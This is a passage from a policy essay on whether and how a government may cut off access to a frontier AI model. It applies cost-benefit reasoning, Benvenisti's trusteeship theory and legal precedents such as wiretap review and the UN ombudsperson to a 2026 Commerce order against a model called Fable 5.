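The last two conditions can be written as a rough inequality. Let *p* be the chance on a given day that someone uses the model for a serious attack, *H* the harm the attack would do, *s* the share of that risk that a cut-off would remove, and *C* the loss the cut-off would cause each day. The cut-off is worth that loss if *p* × *s* × *H* is greater than *C*.

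Suppose *p* is 2 per cent, *H* is 1,000 units and *C* is 10. If the attackers have no other model, *s* is 1, and the cut-off prevents 20 units of expected harm a day, which is more than *C*. If three-quarters of them would use another model instead, *s* falls to a quarter, the benefit falls to 5, and the cut-off does more harm than good. The same would happen if *s* stayed at 1 but tests showed that *p* was 0.5 per cent. An order that was right can therefore become wrong within a week, even if the model does not change.

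The calculation leaves out who estimates the numbers. An official who wants to cut off a company can announce a high *p*, keep the evidence secret and stay in charge of deciding when the danger has passed. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) warns that requiring too little evidence makes access unpredictable, while requiring too much leaves a dangerous system available for too long.

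Buchanan and Keohane would still accept an institution that failed one or two of their three conditions on performance if no feasible alternative existed, the situation without it was sufficiently grim, and it had the means and the will to correct its failing. Commerce could fairly claim in June that nobody else was able to act. It is harder to say whether the situation would have been grim enough without its action, because that depends on evidence Commerce has never published. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days but did not explain what had been wrong or how it would act next time, so there is little sign that it corrected anything beyond the order itself.

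### What a state owes to foreigners

Benvenisti compares today's states to two hundred families living in a crowded block of flats, with nowhere else to move. Since each family's decisions affect the others, he thinks governments should act as trustees of humanity as well as of their own citizens. He gives three grounds in his own summary, *AJIL Symposium* (2013). People cannot control their own lives if decisions taken abroad determine them. Governments must respect the equal worth of all individuals, and so must justify treating foreigners differently. And since the earth belongs to everyone, each state owes the others an explanation for keeping part of it to itself.

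The duties that follow are modest. A state must consider foreigners' interests when it makes policy and give those it affects a voice in the process. It must accommodate them when it loses nothing by doing so, and may have to accept some loss in a catastrophe. Otherwise, it may put its own citizens first. Benvenisti thinks these duties hold even if other states do not reciprocate. European empires used the language of trusteeship to justify ruling other peoples, but his version gives no state a right to intervene abroad.

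In June this would have taken little effort. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, so officials in Washington could have called it about the reported bypass before they acted. The call would have taken about an hour and might have improved their evidence. Commerce could not have given every customer a hearing that afternoon, but it could have invited written comments the following week.

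Benvenisti finds traces of his minimal duties in existing law, such as the rules on passage through straits. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, on the research project he directed, goes further, reporting that the law already imposes some duties towards outsiders. In 2025 the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its advisory opinion on climate change, and Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, argues that the opinion supports his theory in several respects. The opinion gives only limited support for a right to be heard on AI, because it is not binding, the court used the phrase about duties to future generations, and greenhouse gases harm people directly, whereas refusing people access to AI only withholds a benefit.

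Realists, who explain world politics by states' pursuit of power and security, reply that a government facing a dangerous rival cannot safely do any of this. No higher authority will protect a state that waits too long. If it consults widely before restricting a model, it warns its enemies and gives them time to copy what they want. Benvenisti himself cites a 1905 arbitral award in a French railway company's dispute with Venezuela, which held that the government's "own preservation was paramount."

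This reply is strong when a state's survival is at stake. But Venezuela had been fighting a civil war, and nobody has claimed that the United States was in comparable danger from Fable 5. Most access rules respond to much smaller dangers, and many of the people they affect live in allied countries. Realism is more convincing as a prediction that governments will ignore foreigners whenever they can do so without serious harm to themselves. Britain's treatment of neutral traders in the First World War fits that prediction. This suggests that dependent states should not count on a hearing, but they may still be owed one.

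### Five rule-makers compared

The table applies the four accounts to five kinds of rule-maker. Each kind represents the cases described in earlier sections, and the verdicts would change with the details of a case.

| Rule-maker | State consent | Raz: does obeying serve people's own reasons? | Buchanan and Keohane | Notice, reasons and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret licensing letter | Passes, since a state may direct its own companies | Possibly, if officials know more than users, but users cannot tell | Fails on openness; benefit unproven | Fails on all three |
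| Partner list with unpublished criteria | Passes for the same reason | Yes when it gives software maintainers a head start; doubtful for other members | Plausible benefit, little openness | Fails on all three |
| Company's published usage policy | Customers agree; governments need not | Yes on what a model can do safely; weaker on what the law should forbid | Open to criticism, but only the company can change it | Notice and some reasons, little review |
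| Neutral host's even-handed ban on armies | Passes among states that accept the law of neutrality | Yes for residents who want to stay out of the war; less clearly for the armies | Passes if hospitals and banks keep their service | Can give notice and reasons; belligerents can usually only protest |
| Pooled facility with votes | Strong for members, absent for outsiders | Yes where experts choose among proposals | Comes closest, if it publishes its decisions | Good for members, weaker for outsiders |

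The secret letter does worst by every standard except consent, which is a reason to doubt that consent is enough. A state needs nobody's permission to direct a company on its own soil, so the consent standard does not cover the foreigners who lose the service. The other three accounts all favour published criteria. For Raz, they help people recognise an authority worth following. For Buchanan and Keohane, they let outsiders check the authority's performance, and in administrative law they are part of a fair procedure.

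Whether a company's usage policy is legitimate depends much more on which account of legitimacy is applied. On Raz's test, Anthropic has authority on whether its model is reliable enough to choose targets, but none on how much surveillance a democracy should permit. Administrative lawyers would care less about its expertise than about who can hear an appeal. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded at the Vatican's presentation of the papal encyclical on AI that commercial incentives influence developers, so they cannot settle the ethical limits of their systems alone. Fried also points out that an operation might comply with one supplier's policy and break another's. Two well-written, reasonable policies could therefore still leave an army without a usable rule.

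The accounts of legitimacy disagree about the partner list because it may do good in secret. A head start for software maintainers helps all their users, so Raz could accept the list if his account is read as not requiring people to know why they should trust it. Someone who puts procedure first could not accept the list. Buchanan and Keohane would accept short-term secrecy about a flaw more readily than permanent secrecy about how officials choose the list's members.

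Even a pooled facility's rules are harder to justify to outsiders than to members. In the example of three members with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the votes, all three agreed to the rules, although C has no influence when a decision needs 75 per cent. State T, which never joined, depends on the board's will much as it would depend on an American agency's. The all-affected principle and Pettit's view of freedom both count against a club that is fair only to its members. The producer argument supports the club, since only the members paid for the machine. Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution must provide something merely because it has the means. T can fairly ask for notice before it loses a service it already uses, but it needs a further argument to claim a share of the machine.

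### Fast decisions and later checks

A body that must hear everyone before it acts cannot respond quickly to an urgent threat. But it can agree on its criteria and appoint duty officers months in advance, so that only the facts remain to be judged when a threat arises. Turkey closed its straits to warships within four days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine by applying rules written in 1936. EU governments have approved a change to EuroHPC's law in one day by written vote.

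Voting rules can also distinguish between starting a restriction and continuing it. Suppose any member of the three-member facility may suspend a user for three days, but extending the suspension takes more than half of the votes. C could then react at once to a threat on its own territory, but would need A's support to keep the user out after that. If starting the suspension instead took more than 80 per cent of the votes, any one member could block it while the danger grew.

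American surveillance law already works roughly this way. In an emergency the attorney general can authorise wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent, but must apply to a special court within seven days. If the court refuses, the wiretapping must stop, and the government generally cannot use what it collected. However, the court meets in secret and usually hears only the government. Under a similar rule, Commerce would have had to show a judge its evidence against Fable 5 by 19 June, four days before the first customer sued.

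Expiry dates are easier to apply because they need no court. Commerce has a category of export control for newly identified technologies that lapses after a year unless Commerce acts. In January 2020 it used this category for software that trains AI to recognise objects in satellite images. It published the rule and invited comments after the rule took effect. That would have been a more open route in June 2026, although it would not have settled whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Commerce has renewed the control on imagery software more than once, and presidents have renewed the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year. An expiry date does little if the official who issued the rule can extend it with a signature. It works better if an extension requires new evidence or somebody else's approval. A year is also too long for a model that rivals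 may match within months.

Published reasons help people to judge a rule even when officials have to leave something out. In June Commerce could have named the kind of ability that worried it, the evidence it had and what Anthropic needed to fix, without publishing instructions for the bypass. Buchanan and Keohane favour a strong presumption of openness but admit that it has drawbacks, since negotiators who perform for an audience may take harder positions and reach fewer agreements. That risk is a reason to let Commerce and Anthropic negotiate a repair in private, but it does not justify withholding the reason for an order that had already affected millions of people.

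The best-known precedent for review after the event comes from UN sanctions. In 2001 the Security Council listed the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi as a suspected supporter of terrorism, and the EU froze his assets. The EU's highest court held in 2008 that the authorities did not have to warn him first, because he could have moved his money, but that they did have to tell him their reasons afterwards. The same compromise suits a dangerous model. Those who control access to it could act without warning if a warning would defeat the purpose, but would have to explain afterwards. Review can be extremely slow, however, as Kadi had waited almost seven years for that ruling.

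The Security Council responded to such criticism in 2009 by creating an independent ombudsperson. Anyone on its list of suspected al-Qaeda supporters can apply to the ombudsperson for removal, whatever their nationality. Since 2011, when the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the sanctions end by default after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously decides to keep them or a member refers the case to the full Council.

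An official with similar powers over AI access could hear the dentist in Lisbon or a data centre operator in Malaysia, neither of whom is likely to succeed in an American court. Sixty days would be much too long for a hospital to wait, so the time limit would have to be closer to the seven days allowed for wiretaps. The US government would also have to show its evidence to someone it does not control. Governments have sometimes refused to share classified files with the UN ombudsperson, even though the files were about suspected terrorists. They would probably guard evidence about their most capable models, and their companies' security flaws, at least as closely.
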